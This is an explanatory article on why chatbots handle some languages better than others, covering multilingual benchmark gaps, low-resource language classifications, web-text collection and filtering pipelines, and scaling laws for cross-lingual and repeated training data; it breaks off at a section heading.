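# Why chatbots handle some languages better than others, and how the difference is measured

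## What does it take for a chatbot to know a language?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to continue a piece of writing by training on enormous amounts of text. Most chatbots accept questions in dozens of languages, but they do not answer equally well in all of them. A model's language gap is the difference between its score in one language and its score on the same task in English (or another reference language). Some models have a much wider gap than others. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, had nine models play dialogue games in 30 languages and scored them out of 100. GLM-5.2, a Chinese "open-weight" model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), scored 65.6 in English and 40.5 in Irish. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which is available only through a company's service, scored 91.8 in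 English and 84.9 in Irish.

GLM-5.2 scores 25.1 points lower in Irish than in English, and GPT-5.4 scores 6.9 points lower. These gaps between languages are relevant to why chatbots do worse in Irish. An Irish speaker choosing a chatbot wants to know how the models compare in Irish, where GPT-5.4 leads GLM-5.2 by 44.4 points.

A model can have a small language gap and still perform poorly. Apertus 1.5, a small open-weight model in the same test, scored 21.4 in English and 22.0 in Polish. GPT-5.4 scored 2.3 points lower in Polish than in English, but still beat Apertus in Polish by more than 67 points.

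Comparing languages also carries a risk that comparing models does not, because the Irish test may be harder than the English one or badly translated. Native speakers checked the games in six of the 30 languages, and Irish was not one of them. But GPT-5.4 scored 84.9 in Irish, which no model could do on a badly broken test, so most of the points GLM-5.2 loses in Irish must be due to the model itself.

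### How a model picks up a language

A model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, most of which are also called weights. The open-weight models that Hakimov and colleagues tested have between 8 billion and 675 billion parameters. Before training, the parameters are random and so is the output. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, each of which is a whole word, a piece of a word or a single byte.

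Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that, given the words "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

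Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improves those probabilities. Developers run a huge body of text through the model, and at each position an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next. It then calculates the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If the text above continues with "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. A lower loss is better, and researchers report the average over all the tokens in a text. A procedure called gradient descent adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) call this self-supervised training. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label it beforehand. For a leading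 model, the process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Guessing the next word well requires a lot of knowledge. To finish "The square root of 4 is", in another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a model needs some arithmetic. It also needs grammar. The Irish word *a* can mean "his", "her" or "their", and the start of the following noun shows which: *a chat* is "his cat", *a cat* is "her cat", and *a gcat* is "their cat". A model has to learn this rule from its training text. If the text contains plenty of Irish, predictions that ignore the rule keep producing a higher loss, and the parameters shift until the predictions follow it. If there is very little Irish, the rule hardly affects the total loss, and the parameters may never reflect it.

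Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well respond with a list of further questions. Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. Developers train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, then reward or penalise its outputs based on either what people prefer or whether a maths answer or piece of code is correct. Post-training takes less computing than pretraining but more human labour.

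So no stage of training includes lessons in Irish, or even in English. Developers choose the text and the behaviour they reward, and how well a model knows a language depends on what that material contains in that language and in similar ones. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, counted the resources available for 8,168 languages and found at least one grammar for 2,964 of them. But across 112 languages with a reading-comprehension test, models did no better in the languages with more grammars and dictionaries (the correlations were −0.16 and −0.22). They did do better in languages that appear in more of the big collections of web text, with a correlation of 0.60. These correlations can't establish the cause, but they are what one would expect if models learn from running text and get very little from descriptions of a language.

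Outsiders mostly cannot see what data a model was trained on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of how companies build the most advanced models as limited. A company could license Irish books, or pay people to write Irish conversations for post-training, without outsiders knowing. This makes GPT-5.4's Irish score much harder to explain than GLM-5.2's.

### Low-resource languages

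Researchers call a language low-resource if it has little digital text or few labelled datasets. A labelled dataset is text to which people have added something a program can learn from, such as translations or grammatical tags. The usual classification comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six classes based on the number of labelled datasets listed in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, used as a stand-in for unlabelled text.

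| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Warlpiri, Wallisian | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Fijian | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Irish, Zulu | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian, Ukrainian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | Russian, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

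Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of Australia, and Wallisian, a Pacific language, are both in class 0, as are nearly nine in ten of the languages.

The classes are becoming outdated. Wikipedia is often a poor guide to how much text a language has, as the thesis *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for African languages in particular. *BYOL* (2026), a framework for adding languages to existing models, instead bases its tiers on word counts in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text. A language with up to 5 million words is extreme-low-resource, up to 2 billion low, up to 100 billion mid, and above that high. Still, the old classes get the broad order right. Massoud and Ahmadi scored each language from 0 to 100 on its current resources, and when they compared two languages from different classes, the one in the higher class had the higher score 96.2% of the time.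 Scores vary widely within a class, from 0 to 60 in Class 0 alone.

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how many resources it has. Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch, which has around 29 million native speakers, with Somali, which has around 18 million. At the time, Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500, and the catalogues listed 69 datasets that included Dutch and two that included Somali. Across all the languages with population figures, Massoud and Ahmadi found a correlation of only 0.456 between speakers and resources. They also searched the titles and abstracts of some 80,000 research papers and found 1,073 languages labelled "low-resource" or something similar. The smallest had a few hundred speakers and the largest over a billion.

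How well a chatbot knows a language depends on how much people write in it in a form that a program can collect from the web. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers, yet *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) puts it in the lowest of three resource tiers because the Philippine internet is largely in English. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu and colleagues, 2024), a review of 150 papers on the subject, found the same pattern in work on Indigenous languages, whose speakers switch to English or Spanish for technology and chatting, so the text is never written. Schools, governments and money increase the amount of text in some small languages. Basque and Welsh have far more resources than their populations would suggest, which Massoud and Ahmadi attribute to dedicated work by institutions and communities.

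The way researchers label text also affects a language's score. Malay has about 250 million speakers by a broad count but scores only 24 on Massoud and Ahmadi's index, mostly because researchers classify text from the wider Malay group as Indonesian, which ranks 11th in the world.

Two languages in the same class can also have very different prospects. Nigatu and colleagues compare two class 1 languages, Cherokee and Greenlandic. Cherokee is endangered and has around 2,000 speakers, while Greenlandic has about 50,000, is an official language and is used in schools. More Greenlandic text will probably appear over time without any effort from people in AI, which is harder to imagine for Cherokee. This is why *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) prefers the term "low-resourced", since outside factors cause the shortage and it can change.

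### Four abilities under one name

Even if a model has been trained on a fair amount of Irish, whether it "knows Irish" depends on the task. People often fail to distinguish at least four abilities: grammar, comprehension, knowledge of the places where people speak the language, and conversation.

Grammar determines which sentences a language allows. Researchers often test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". They compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences and count a success if the grammatical one gets more. Asking a chatbot outright whether a sentence is correct gives worse results. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reviews two experiments on this, both in English. Dentella and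 colleagues found in 2023 that models answered such questions at close to chance level, with a tendency to say yes. In 2025, Song and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same pairs and found that chat models' probabilities showed grammatical knowledge that their answers did not. A low grammar score can therefore result from the test method.

Comprehension means getting the right information out of a text, including who did what to whom and what follows from it. It does not require perfect grammar, and many people read a foreign language better than they write it. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) adapted an English test built on short scenarios into 11 more languages from different families, and found that the models' comprehension varied with the language.

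A model can learn about the places where people speak a language from text in another language. A great deal of English text describes Ireland, so a model could answer questions about Ireland very well and still write poor Irish. A high score on an exam translated from English into Irish would not prove much about its Irish either. Burkert and colleagues make this point about translated knowledge tests in general, which mostly require recalling facts and may not cover the target language's grammar.

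Conversation draws on all of this and also requires other skills, such as following an instruction over several turns and keeping track of what the other person has said. Hakimov and colleagues use dialogue games to test conversation.

A score on one of the four abilities is weak evidence about the others. Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models in 30 languages on translation and on spotting grammatical errors, and many models that translated competently scored close to chance on the errors. The best score for spotting errors was 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the usual mistake was to accept an ungrammatical sentence. The scores were low partly because linguists wrote the sentences to be difficult and kept the ones on which leading models did worst. The models were also asked directly whether a sentence was grammatical, the method on which chat models do worst. But the scores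 for grammar and translation also correlated only moderately across models.

Hakimov and colleagues also found only a loose link between conversation and knowledge. They ranked five models by their game scores in English and compared that order with the models' results on other tests. Of the ten possible pairs of models, seven came out in the same order on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and six did on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. Random ordering would match five on average. With so few models, these figures are only a rough indication, and they come from English, the language in which every model has had the most training text.

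Nobody can make even this kind of check for most languages, because the tests do not exist. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 multilingual benchmarks. Languages in Joshi's top class had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 languages covered from the bottom three classes typically had tests for one to three. In class 0, over half of the testing was translation and sorting texts into categories such as positive and negative, and about 1% tested whether a model follows instructions.

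## How much text is there in each language, and how good is it?

Most of the text that models learn from comes from the web. The largest open collection comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies billions of public web pages and shares the copies for free. Companies also run their own crawls and license books and news archives, but they seldom publish the amounts, so Common Crawl is outsiders' best guide to how much text exists in each language.

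English leads, but estimates of its share of the web range from 22% to nearly half. W3Techs (2026), which surveys the technology behind websites, put English at 49.7% of the websites whose language it knew in June 2026, with Spanish at 6.1% and German at 6.0%. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) puts English at nearly half of all web addresses. In *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), about 40% of Common Crawl's documents passed the test for English. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, found only 22% of pages in English on the million most visited sites in *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026). It counts the other-language versions of multilingual sites, which it argues that older methods miss. The 22% figure is inconclusive because it comes from the first run of a new program and covers only popular sites.

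Training collections contain yet another mixture of languages. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) presents what is probably the largest open multilingual collection, with 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages. English makes up 55% of it. By the paper's count, English makes up 78% of FineWeb and FineWeb2 combined, 38% of Google's MADLAD-400 and 35% of the previous HPLT release. Some of this difference comes from how the collections handle repeated pages. The FineWeb team removes repeats within each snapshot of the web for English, but across all snapshots for other languages. A page that Common Crawl saved ten times can therefore count ten times if it is in English, but only once if it is in Polish. HPLT 3.0 treats English, Russian and Chinese the way FineWeb treats English.

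### Text per speaker

The table shows the number of words in FineWeb2 and the number of speakers for each language. FineWeb2 leaves out English. The speaker figures are rounded from commonly cited estimates and include second-language speakers.

| Language | Words in FineWeb2 | Speakers | Words per speaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Icelandic | 1.7 billion | 0.35 million | 4,800 |
| German | 262 billion | 135 million | 1,900 |
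| Basque | 0.71 billion | 0.8 million | 900 |
| Bengali | 6.2 billion | 280 million | 22 |
| Hindi | 11.2 billion | 610 million | 18 |
| Gujarati | 0.93 billion | 65 million | 14 |
| Swahili | 0.57 billion | 85 million | 7 |
| Amharic | 0.24 billion | 60 million | 4 |

Hindi has more than six times as much text as Icelandic, though Icelandic has over 200 times as much per speaker. The total word count is the better guide to what a model can learn, while text per speaker measures how well the web serves a language's speakers.

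The speaker numbers are uncertain, especially for Swahili, where estimates run from about 80 million to 200 million. Counting only its roughly 5 million native speakers gives Swahili about 110 words per speaker, still well below Basque. The Hindi count includes only text in the Devanagari script, though many people type Hindi in Latin letters online. Neither correction comes close to closing the gap.

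More recent crawls look much the same. In a crawl from August 2026, 0.0127% of pages were in Gujarati, or about one in 7,900, and 0.0046% were in Amharic, or about one in 22,000. These figures come from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated tabulation of Common Crawl's statistics.

Deliberate collection helps, but the resulting datasets are still small. According to Common Crawl, the largest validated dataset of African text and speech so far has 19 billion tokens in 40 languages. HPLT 3.0 has 73 billion tokens in Finnish alone, though Finnish has fewer than 6 million speakers.

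### From web page to training text

These totals are what remains after much sorting and discarding, and small languages lose out at nearly every stage. FineWeb2 is a good example because Penedo and colleagues tested their choices by training small models on data with and without each step. They began with almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots, from 2013 to April 2024, dropped addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, and ran a program that pulls the main text out of a page's code. The snapshots already lacked anything the crawler could not reach, including private messages and pages behind a login. They therefore miss most of what is said or written in languages that people mostly speak, or write only to friends.

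The next step is to identify the language of each document. Developers use small, fast programs that look at short sequences of letters, because running a large model over billions of documents would cost too much. These programs can only assign labels they were trained to assign, so pages in other languages are either lost or mislabeled. One widely used program covers 176 languages. Penedo and colleagues chose GlotLID, which covers 1,880, because they judged the extra coverage worth it even though models trained on its output did slightly worse in the lower-resource languages they tested.

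A missing label can also contaminate the data for a similar language. The program that labelled text for HPLT 3.0 had no label for Serbian in Latin script, so most of that text went into the Bosnian collection and some into the Croatian one. FineWeb2 may have a similar problem, because it has more Bosnian (9.1 billion words) than Croatian (6.6 billion), although more people speak Croatian.

Even when the program has a label for a small language, pages mislabeled from a much larger one can outnumber the real ones. Suppose a crawl contains a billion pages in Spanish and 100,000 in Asturian, a related language of northern Spain, and the program mislabels one Spanish page in a thousand as Asturian. Even that low error rate would add a million Spanish pages to the Asturian collection. If the program also found every real Asturian page, about 91% of the collection would still be Spanish. Penedo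 and colleagues report that real collections for small languages with a large relative are sometimes more than 90% contaminated in this way.

Developers can discard documents that the program labelled with low confidence. The best cut-off that Penedo and colleagues found for Swahili removed almost 65% of the documents with that label. To avoid tuning every language by hand, they set each cut-off at one standard deviation below the language's median confidence score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. For small languages, they also listed words that are common in the language but rare in others, and looked for documents that contained none of them. In about a third of the 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents had none of the listed words. Removing these documents made the data almost 30% more accurate for some of the three languages they checked by hand.

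Some mislabeled text still gets through. FineWeb2 contains 506 million words of Middle High German, a form of German that people stopped using around 1500, and only 570 million of Swahili. The Middle High German is in only 84,495 documents, which average about 6,000 words each. A few may be editions of medieval poems, but most of the text is probably mislabeled. The sizes given for other small languages may include similar errors.

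Developers next remove repeated documents, usually with a method called MinHash. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words, compares compact fingerprints of those runs, and groups documents that are nearly the same. Developers keep one document from each group. This removes little real text, but it shows how little distinct text some collections held. In the previous HPLT release, which removed repeats only within each crawl, more than 20 languages had at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia. After Oepen and colleagues removed repeats across all crawls, only seven did.

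Finally, rules remove pages that look like junk, usually based on how often words repeat, how long they are, and how many lines end in punctuation. Rules written for English can work badly in other languages, since German words are longer than English ones and Chinese words shorter. FineWeb2 therefore adapts the rules to each language, mostly by treating that language's Wikipedia as normal text. For one group of rules, the cut-off is set to remove 10% of that Wikipedia. Penedo and colleagues trained 207 small models to choose between ways of adapting the rules, and the chosen rules improved results in all nine test languages. Swahili was among the test languages with the least text, so the tests give little evidence about languages with a hundredth as much.

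MADLAD-400 illustrates how unevenly these rules affect languages, because Google released it both before and after the final filtering. *Fixing the Foundation* (Kudugunta, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the people who built the dataset, reports that the total fell by about half, from 7.8 billion documents to 4.0 billion, while the median per language fell by 94%, from 27,000 documents to 1,700. Much of the removed text was rubbish, so the loss of real text was smaller than these figures suggest, but the rules also removed some real writing. A sentence counted as questionable if its language label differed from that of the whole document, and a document was removed if more than 20% of its sentences were questionable. A page in Māori with frequent quotations in English could fail on that rule alone, as could a page in a small language whose sentences the program confused with a larger one.

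FineWeb2 has text in 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 1,226 of them have more than 100 documents, and 203 have at least 10,000. A later collection, *DCAD-2000* (2025), covers 2,282 languages but puts 2,003 of them in its lowest class, "very low". So a collection that covers a thousand languages can have very little text in most of them.

### What people found when they read the text

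Two members of the MADLAD-400 team inspected 20 documents in each of the 498 languages in the dataset's first version, dividing the languages partly by which scripts they could read. The team dropped 79 languages because most of the text was noise or there were too few documents, which left 419. Text from the Bible made up a significant part of the data in 141 languages, and Jehovah's Witnesses' publications did in 37.

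The team also fixed problems they found while reading the text. Much Burmese text online, for instance, uses an older encoding called Zawgyi, which turns into scrambled characters when a program reads it as standard Unicode, so the team converted it to Unicode. They also removed Chinese pages containing words typical of pornography, which cut the number of Chinese documents by 17% and the size of the files by 56%.

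Twenty documents is a small sample, and the auditors did not speak most of the languages. They could spot the Bible, or a page in the wrong alphabet. Kudugunta notes that they could not detect fluent-looking nonsense or machine-translated text, so the 419 languages that were kept are the ones in which the auditors saw nothing badly wrong.

Oepen and colleagues had native or fluent speakers check the text instead, which limited them to 23 languages. The speakers read between 50 and 1,000 documents each, 348 on average. For most languages, almost every document was in the right language. The Bosnian sample was the worst, with an estimated 66–75% in another language (mostly Serbian), followed by Asturian with 19–31% (often Spanish). Oepen and colleagues had trained one set of models on this data before the speakers found the problem.

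The same readers marked text that contained leftover menus, cut-off sentences or similar debris. They marked 29–43% of the English text and 7–16% of the Yoruba text, so a small language's web text is not necessarily dirtier. Judgements also varied widely between readers. One Czech reader called 34% of texts unnatural, and another called 1% unnatural.

Religious text is less clearly a flaw, because it is usually correct and carefully translated, but a model trained on little else in a language gets almost no examples of conversation, news or recipes in it. Penedo and colleagues found that in 70% of FineWeb2's collections, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. They blame the shortage of other text online and the language-identification programs, which tend to recognise scripture because the Bible was their only clean training text in many languages.

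Another way to judge the text is to train models on it. Oepen and colleagues trained a small model on 100 billion tokens from each of four collections, separately for each language. Averaged over seven European languages, MADLAD-400 gave the best results, followed by HPLT 3.0, with FineWeb and the older HPLT release tied for third. MADLAD-400 is the smallest of the four, and they do not know why it did best. Because each collection supplied the same number of tokens, the test compares quality but not quantity, where the newer collections are ahead. They had to leave out Basque and Galician because scores in those languages did not rise reliably during training.

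### Machine-translated text

Machine translation is the hardest kind of bad text for audits to measure. Because it is cheap, website owners use it to fill out pages in languages they don't speak, and volunteers use it to build up sites in small languages. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes well-meaning contributors who post machine translations they lack the skill to check. The errors stay online, and developers collect them as training data.

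This could do the most harm on Wikipedia, which is one of the few sources of text for many small languages. Those editions have so few readers that one can go badly wrong without anyone noticing. In 2020 it came out that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written thousands of articles in the Scots Wikipedia, largely in English with altered spelling. A translation program can now produce the same kind of text much faster. Penedo and colleagues found a related problem when they took lists of common words from each language's Wikipedia. Some editions contained so much English that many of the words listed were English.

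Poor machine-made text in a small language could lead to more of it. When someone publishes such text, the identification program accepts it because the words and letters are roughly right. The text also passes the filters, and if it is on Wikipedia it shifts their standard, since developers set the filters' cut-offs from Wikipedia. A model trained on the result picks up the errors, and people then use that model to write more pages. The bad pages would be a small share of the text in a large language, but in a language with a few thousand documents, one careless contributor could supply most of the documents.

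The evidence for the whole loop is thin. Each step is well supported or at least very plausible on its own, but none of these audits measured how much of any language's text is machine-translated, or how much worse a model became as a result. Oepen and colleagues counted "very obvious" machine translation, but grouped it with keyword lists and boilerplate. That category came to 24–30% in Czech, which has plenty of text, and 0–5% in Yoruba. These figures don't suggest that the problem is concentrated in small languages, but Yoruba, with tens of millions of speakers, isn't the most exposed case, and readers can't flag translations that look natural.

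Machine translation is not always harmful as training data. Oepen and colleagues translated about 128 billion tokens of good English text into 36 languages and varieties, producing some 3.3 trillion tokens. Early experiments with small models were encouraging, but they want larger studies before anyone relies on the method. They chose well-written originals, used good translation systems and labelled the result, whereas translated pages found on the web come with none of these safeguards. They also included only languages that already have a decent translation system. The list includes Irish, Maltese and Icelandic, but every language on it except Turkish is European. Common Crawl describes a 2026 research project on six low-resource languages that uses translated text differently. The project trains a program on translated text to recognise good text, then uses it to filter the noisy web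 data in MADLAD-400.

### What developers disclose about their mixtures

After collecting text, developers decide how much of each language to use, but few disclose their choices. Meta reported that about 8% of the training tokens for Llama 3, released in 2024, were not in English. The Swiss universities behind Apertus, released in 2025, reported about 40%, in more than 1,800 languages. Each model trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so Llama 3 had about 1.2 trillion non-English tokens and Apertus about 6 trillion.

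HPLT 3.0 contains 13 trillion non-English tokens, so for the larger languages Llama 3's 8% was a choice, not the result of a shortage. Text in small languages is scarce. HPLT 3.0 has 3.2 billion tokens of Basque. A developer can repeat them, and Kudugunta describes a method that balances the languages in the mixture but limits each to ten passes. Ten passes over the Basque text come to 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token training run, and the later passes add no new text.

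Giving other languages a large share of the training text does not guarantee a good model either. Apertus 1.5, the later version, did poorly in Hakimov and colleagues' games in both English and Polish.

Other developers of open-weight models give less detail. Alibaba reported that Qwen3 (2025) trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, and Google stated that Gemma 3 (2025) supports more than 140 languages. Neither company reported how much text came from each language. Without those figures, a count of languages is of little use, since a language may have contributed a hundred documents or a hundred million.

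The companies behind the leading closed models publish even less, apart from occasional hints. Kudugunta, who worked at Google while writing the thesis, mentions in its acknowledgements having brought several of its techniques to the development of Gemini, but not which ones or for which languages. When someone explains a closed model's strength in a language by the amount of text it was trained on, they are inferring that amount from the model's score, and a better filter or translated text could produce the same score.

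## How far does more text help, and can one language's text help another?

Nobody outside a company can check how much Irish or Basque text went into its chatbot, so researchers train their own models to measure how much more text helps. They train many small models that differ in size, amount of text and mixture of languages, and measure each model's loss on text it has not seen. They then fit a formula, called a scaling law, that predicts the loss of models nobody has trained yet.

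The largest public study of this kind across languages is *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025). It reports 774 training experiments on text from MADLAD-400, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Some models were trained on one language, some on two, and others on up to 420. The team tested them in 48 languages, using a version of the loss that can be compared across languages even when their text splits into different numbers of tokens.

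A low loss on web text does not guarantee a good chatbot, or even a good exam score. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 40 billion of them English. In one model, the rest of the text was divided among 25 other languages in proportion to how much text each has on the web. In the other, the smaller languages got a larger share. The two models had almost identical losses in English (2.678 and 2.675), but they scored 50.1% and 43.2% on English benchmarks. Longpre and colleagues measured only loss and did no post-training. Their largest model is also no bigger than the smallest open-weight chatbot that Hakimov and colleagues tested. Their results describe how models learn to predict text in a language, which is only part of the reason chatbots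 differ.

### The scaling law

The law of Longpre and colleagues is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_eff^β

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of model parameters, and D_eff is the effective amount of training text, in tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, since nobody can predict with certainty what a writer will put next. A and B set how much loss a small model and a shortage of text add, respectively, and the exponents α and β set how fast those losses shrink as the model and the text grow. Researchers fit E, A, B, α and β to the results of real training runs.

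Their fit for models trained only on English shows diminishing returns from more text. E is 0.67, and the limited size of a model with 2 billion parameters adds 0.07 to the loss. Limited text adds 0.30 with 10 billion tokens, 0.12 with 100 billion and 0.05 with a trillion. The first tenfold increase therefore lowers the loss by about 0.19, and the second by only 0.07. An extra billion tokens lowers the loss far more for a language with little text than for English.

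The formula also gives the model size and amount of text that produce the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. Computing is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. The table shows the ratio of tokens to parameters that gives the lowest loss, calculated from the published single-language fits, and the largest model that could be trained at that ratio on each language's text in MADLAD-400 without repeating any of it.

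| Language | Unique tokens in MADLAD-400 | Best tokens per parameter | Largest model without repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 2.8 trillion | 160 | 18 billion parameters |
| Russian | 705 billion | 160 | 4.3 billion |
| French | 363 billion | 130 | 2.7 billion |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 110 | 1.1 billion |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 170 | 47 million |
| Swahili | 0.77 billion | 200 | 4 million |

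The best ratios are similar, but the model sizes in the last column differ by a factor of more than 4,000. These sizes depend on the fit. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), a study of English text, found a best ratio of only about 25 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the Hindi text would be enough for a model with about 320 million parameters and the Swahili text for one with 31 million, both still far smaller than any current chatbot.

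Longpre and colleagues plotted the best combinations of model size and text for these six languages and found that the single-language curves were nearly parallel. They conclude that extra text and extra parameters bring similar returns in each language. One language can still have a higher loss than another for the same amount of text. Whether some languages are harder to learn in this sense is a separate dispute.

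Part of this resemblance comes from the shape of the formula. In all 18 published fits, α and β are equal, and with equal exponents the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same at every scale, whatever the language. In the fits for models trained on one language with a tokeniser built for it, the exponents vary from 0.26 for Swahili to 0.64 for French. The Swahili fit also has an E of zero, which would mean a perfect model could predict Swahili without error. No human language is that predictable, so the individual numbers for languages with little text are unreliable, and the similar ratios are better evidence that languages scale alike.

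A model trained on one language also needs less computing to reach a given loss than one trained on many languages or one that uses a multilingual tokeniser. The difference is largest for English, probably because English gains less from other languages than they gain from it.

### Three sources of text

How well a chatbot handles Basque depends partly on its training text in other languages. Earlier scaling laws used the number of tokens in the target language, in one language family, or in all languages together. Longpre and colleagues instead add up three sources to get D_eff. Text in the target language counts in full. Text in up to three other languages is weighted by τ, which the researchers fit separately for each language from the training runs. All remaining text shares one weight. The law predicted better when they chose the three languages most common alongside the target language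 in the training mixtures than when they chose the three expected to help most.

Suppose a model reads 3 billion tokens of Basque, 100 billion of Spanish and a trillion in other languages. If Spanish had a weight of 0.1 and the other languages 0.01 (both weights are invented), D_eff for Basque would be 3 + 10 + 10 = 23 billion tokens, with 20 billion coming from Spanish and the other languages. The same 20 billion would make no visible difference to English, which has trillions of tokens of its own.

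To test the law, the researchers fitted it to some of their runs and used it to predict the loss in the others. They report R², the share of the variation in loss that a formula explains. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and a negative value means they are worse than guessing the average every time.

| What the formula counts | All held-out runs | Largest models | New language mixtures |
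| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target language only | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| Target and all other text | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Target, three named languages and the rest | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Almost all of the improvement on most runs comes from counting the other languages' text. Giving particular languages their own weights helps only when the mixture is new, which is the case that matters to a developer planning a new model. An earlier law by He and colleagues, which groups languages by family, scored 0.70 on new mixtures.

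### Reading the same text again

When the text in a language runs out, a developer can repeat it. A repeated token is usually worth less than a new one, so Longpre and colleagues discount repeats in all three sources. If a model reads D tokens from a language that has only U unique tokens, and D is larger than U, the text counts as

S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ]

The number λ sets how fast repeats lose value. Suppose a model reads a language's 10 billion unique tokens three times, or 30 billion tokens in total, with λ set to 1 for illustration. D/U − 1 is 2, and e^(−2) is about 0.135, so the bracket comes to 1.865 and the 30 billion tokens count as about 18.6 billion. The second reading adds 6.3 billion and the third only 2.3 billion. With this λ, the total could never exceed 20 billion, however many times the model read the text.

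The curves for Hindi and Swahili bend upward at the end, while those for the larger languages do not, because the models run out of new Hindi and Swahili text early. Each further improvement then takes more computing than the last.

The discount for repeated text should probably be smaller than λ = 1 gives, at least for the first repeat. Chai and Xiong trained English models of 23 million to 361 million parameters and found that a second reading was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of new text. A λ of 0.2 gives a value in that range, and with it the 30 billion tokens in the example would count as 26.5 billion.

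The value of repeated text falls after the second reading. On average, repeats were worth half as much as new text after four or five readings in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten in runs with 300. Too much repetition can also do harm. In about a quarter of the runs where Chai and Xiong could make the comparison, a model that repeated its text ended with a higher loss than one that read the same text once. Formulas based on effective text cannot predict this, because the lowest value they can give a repeat is zero. The law of Longpre and colleagues has the same limitation, so it probably overestimates performance in languages whose text a model reads dozens of times.

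These experiments repeated all of the training text, whereas developers of multilingual models repeat only the scarce languages. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this case at Apple with more than 2,000 training runs, reported in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. They limited German to between 50 million and a billion tokens, mixed it with plentiful English, and varied the share of German. The best number of passes through the German text reached 15 to 20, far above the common rule of thumb of four. They attribute this to the constant supply of new English text, which keeps the model learning and stops it from simply memorising the German. French and Swahili gave similar results.

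The best share of the scarce language depends on the total amount of training text. With 50 million German tokens, the best share is 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. The larger model was trained on over five times as much text, so in both cases the German is read about 20 times. Larger models started to memorise the German sooner but still reached a lower loss than smaller ones. The models in this study had at most 805 million parameters. Chai and Xiong found that, with a fixed amount of text, the best number of readings fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A commercial model may therefore tolerate fewer than 15 readings of a small language.

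The results also suggest that developers can filter too strictly. Sedova and colleagues compared training on a small set of the best English documents with training on larger sets that included slightly worse ones. After 30 billion tokens, a model trained on the top 10% of documents had a loss of 2.33 on high-quality text, against 2.80 for one that kept repeating the top 1% (lower is better). MADLAD-400's final filters removed most of the documents in the typical language. Where those documents were real writing, a looser filter would probably have been better than repeating the remaining text more often.

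### Which languages help each other

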